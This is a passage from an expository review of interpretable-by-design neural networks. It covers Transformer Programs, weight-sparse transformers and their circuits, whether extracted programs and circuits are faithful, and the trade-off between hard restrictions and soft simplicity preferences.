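Even this tiny network has a huge hypothesis space. Each variable has ten possible values, so each head's table can take 10¹⁰ forms. The earlier head also has 2³ ways to choose the three variables it uses, and the later head has 3³, which makes about 2 × 10²² combinations. That is too many to try one by one, so training, as in ∂ILP, starts with probabilities over the options and adjusts them by gradient descent. Lowering a setting called the temperature during training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. At the end, a fixed procedure keeps the most probable option for each choice and prints the network as a Python program with the same outputs.

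### Accuracy and program length

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others:

| Task | Correct output tokens | Lines of code | Lines after automatic shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count how many symbols are equally frequent | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
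| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

Ordinary transformers did better than the restricted networks on most of these tasks. Both kinds of network got worse with longer inputs and more symbols, but the restricted ones declined faster, and in the hardest setting the gap was more than 50 percentage points.

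On real text the results were closer. The restricted network scored 76.1 on F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, when finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5. On four text-classification datasets, the two scored within three points of each other. But on three of the four, a simple method that ignores word order came within about a point of the restricted network, so these datasets hardly test what a transformer adds.

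The programs are much longer than they need to be. Reversing a sequence takes three steps: find the length, work out which position each token must come from, and copy it. Friedman and colleagues can write this in three lines, while the learned program has 713. Some of the excess comes from the format, which lists the possible values one by one and includes library functions. The rest comes from what the network learned. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head looks for a 1 when it fills the early positions and for a 4 when it fills most of the later ones. If it finds the digit, it makes that digit more likely at the position being filled. A reader can follow this head easily, but has to add up the effects of all the heads to know what the program will output.

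Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that large programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and they did not test the programs on readers. They also tried a looser restriction that lets a value match several others, such as all smaller numbers, which makes a natural sorting method easier to express. The networks did about as well as before, but their programs were harder to understand.

### Reading a program to find its faults

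In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks on nine tasks and scored complete answers as well as single tokens. Their best initial program for ranking symbols by frequency got 83% of the tokens right but only 16% of the complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75% and 3%.

A program with a perfect score on complete answers can still contain a fault. One program for counting symbols was right on every test input, but a solver that searches for counterexamples found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4, where it outputs six at each position instead of seven. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly but then has to choose its answer from the labels 1 to 6, because no training example had seven in its answer.

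Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs need that answer. If all inputs were equally likely, a random test of 2,000 would include at least one of the six about 3.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, and all five then answered every possible input correctly. Another network of the same design had failed on 42 inputs, including some where the right answer, six, was available, so the missing label was not the only problem.

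The ranking program was much harder to read, with over 2,000 lines and 96 learned parts. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in second place to how the program weights a correct count. One head counts four 4s, and the program multiplies this count by learned weights. This lowers the score for answering 3 by 8.6 but the score for answering 4 by only 1.4, so the program answers 4. They explained this error but did not recover the full ranking method. A larger network trained on more suitable data also got this input wrong, returning 4, 1, 1.

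### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) use a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They force most of the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its parts, to be zero. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

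The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They then looked for each task's circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task alone.

To find the circuit, Gao and colleagues run another round of training in which every node (a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads or writes) has an on-off switch. The model's weights stay fixed, and nodes that are off are held at their average value over the training data. The aim is to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the task's error at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They measure the circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16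 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction) that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

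Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, since the prediction could have been wrong. But the team studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

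### The cost, and what it means for existing models

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial language models have.

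Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because hardware is faster at dense computation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the computation needed, but they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or to match the most capable models.

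Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the internal values of each model into those of the other at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. Both tests used four-layer models, and changing an output in the expected direction does not prove that the dense model normally computes it the way the sparse model does.

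Later work supports the claim about circuit size, with exceptions. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Sparsity also seems to matter most during training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that when researchers removed weights from an image model after training, its circuits became slightly larger.

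*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies sparse training to a harder subject, predicting steps in computer-checked mathematical proofs. Its models have about 416 million weights and the same depth and width as most of those in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they are much less sparse, with at most 90% of the weights at zero. In the model used to draw circuits, 75% are zero, which leaves a typical neuron with about 500 of 2,048 possible incoming connections, compared with only a handful if one weight in a thousand were nonzero.

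### When an extracted program differs from the model

Another approach is to train a network and then extract a readable program from it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this for small transformers trained on formal problems. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Friedman and colleagues modelled their programs on it. According to the paper, short RASP-like programs exist inside some networks that also work on inputs longer than their training examples, and a computer can extract these programs automatically.

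An extracted program helps an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the network for the same reasons. Lee and colleagues compared a network with the program extracted from it partway through training, when the network could still mix several options. The network got 90.5% of complete additions right, while the program got 14.2%, because the network's calculation depended on mixtures that extraction removes. By the end of training, when the choices were nearly discrete, the run's accuracy had fallen to 56.1%.

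A gap that large is easy to notice. Drori found differences that a test on ordinary inputs would miss. One of his tasks used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the model has to choose between "him" and "her". All the sentences he used to find the circuit had one male and one female name, so two different rules give the right answer:

| Names in the sentence | Use the gender of the first name | Use the opposite of the second name's gender |
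|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Rita, Alex | her | her |
| Leo, Alex | him | her |

(Alex is a male name in these stories.)

When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been using the second name alone. Drori searched for a circuit 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the error target. Many of those 77 circuits followed the wrong rule, giving the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender.

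More test sentences of the original kind would not have exposed the problem, because the two rules agree on all of them. An ILP learner faces the same ambiguity when several hypotheses fit its examples. Its user may not know which rule is right, but can see which one the system will apply. With an extracted circuit, the network may apply a different rule from the one the user sees.

Drori also gave the procedure a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the normal pronoun task had about 10 nodes. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense task. By choosing which nodes to switch off, the search can assemble a circuit for behaviour that the full model does not have.

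As Drori says, these results count against the method of finding circuits more than against sparse training. He also set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

Gao and colleagues checked that switching off a circuit badly damages the model's performance on the task, which would be less likely if the circuit were an artifact of the search. They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the nodes outside the circuit may take any values they had during training. A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off, since a faithful circuit should still perform the task whichever ones are chosen.

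### Why the ILP results do not carry over

An ILP user supplies predicates such as `parent` and `employed`, and every learned rule ultimately refers to them. Containment tests depend on this shared vocabulary. In a Transformer Program, only the tokens and positions start with a known meaning. Later variables have names like `attn_0_0_outputs`, and their values can be arbitrary codes. In one bracket-checking program, the value 13 means that a closing bracket does not match the opening bracket before it.

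A reader can work this out by tracing the variable back to the tokens, as they would with one of Metagol's invented predicates. Variables that group words are harder to interpret. One value in the program for finding names covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", which suggests places and dates without defining either.

The internal parts of a weight-sparse model have no labels, so researchers have to infer what each one does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often the role of a single nonzero weight can be described briefly. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. To test the description, they restored the weight only at the places that matched it. The description passed if this recovered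 at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the sampled weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% in a second sparse model passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly raised the share that passed, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes there.

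The search completeness of a system like Popper does not transfer either. Friedman and colleagues tested their training method on reversing sequences with up to 16 tokens and 16 symbols, a task for which they knew the space contained a correct program. From random starting points, three runs got 23% to 24% of the tokens right. They then set the attention heads and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand and trained the rest. Two runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%. When they left only the second head's table random, accuracy dropped to between 18% and 40%.

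As with ∂ILP, a designer whose network does badly can't tell whether the restriction or the training is to blame. Proofs like Cropper and Tourret's, about which programs a set of templates can express, would show whether the restricted network can express a solution, but not whether training can find it.

Restricting a network's form also does not determine what its parts mean. In the bracket circuit, the strength of one signal indicates whether a position is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues tested how common such graded signals are by allowing each node in a circuit only two values and measuring how much the error increased. The results were noisy, but networks with fewer nonzero weights generally had smaller circuits whose nodes were harder to reduce to two values. A tighter limit on connections may therefore make each remaining connection carry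 more information.

Transformer Programs have a similar gap. All their tables are discrete, but the last step scores each possible answer by adding up decimal weights. In the ranking program, that step turned a correct count into a wrong answer, and the readable `if` statements before it contain no mistake.

### A hard restriction or a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues against restricting the hypothesis space to prevent overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). He recommends a flexible space with a soft preference for simple solutions that fit the data. The learner should then choose a simple solution if one exists, but it can still represent a complicated truth that a hard restriction would have excluded.

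The obvious worry is that a larger space contains more hypotheses that fit by luck. Wilson answers it with long-established bounds on error, one of which applies to any countable set of hypotheses. Before seeing the data, the designer gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

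true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The number of hypotheses does not appear in the formula, only the weight of the one the learner returns.

For example, the earlier space for the `last` task has 5,788,503 hypotheses. With equal weights, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 9.6 percentage points. The designer could instead give these hypotheses half of the total weight and spread the other half over everything else the language can express. This removes the risk of excluding the solution and raises the term for each of the original hypotheses only to 9.8 points.

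This is a good argument about accuracy on new data from the same source, but it does not address two other reasons for a restriction. The bound does not account for the time needed to search the larger space, which is often why ILP users set limits. It also does not guarantee the form of the final model. Under a soft preference, an auditor may receive a short program or an unreadable one, depending on the data and how well training went.

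CORELS has a soft preference for short lists, and its penalty per rule caps the length of an optimal list. The cap applies to the list CORELS returns because CORELS proves that this list is optimal. Gradient descent does not prove that the network it finds is optimal, so a penalty on complexity only makes a simple network more likely.

The best reply from advocates of models that are readable by design is that a hard restriction holds however training goes. Every Transformer Program, even a bad one, converts into code. This let Lee and colleagues find the missing label 7 in a program with a perfect test score and then correct the training data. A test alone would have revealed the wrong answer but not its cause. The reply is weaker for the ranking program, whose code is too long for anyone to have understood as a whole.

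Enforcing a restriction can work at least as well as encouraging it. Gao and colleagues compared their method of zeroing weights with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights in a small language-modelling task. The penalty gave slightly higher error at every level of sparsity. This does not contradict Wilson's view of unrestricted models, since dense models still predict better for the same computation. But it suggests that someone who has already decided to have a sparse model gains little from using a penalty instead of enforcing sparsity directly.

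The two approaches can also be combined. ILP systems typically use a hard language bias together with a preference for fewer literals, and Friedman and colleagues propose adding a preference for more interpretable programs within their restricted space. Such a preference might replace a 700-line program for a three-step task with a shorter one, if training could find it.

The value of a restriction also depends on how readable unrestricted networks are. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a description of a computation as features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to untangle a model's internal values. If circuits from ordinary models pass tests like Drori's, it will be hard to justify using at least 100 times as much computation on a sparse model.
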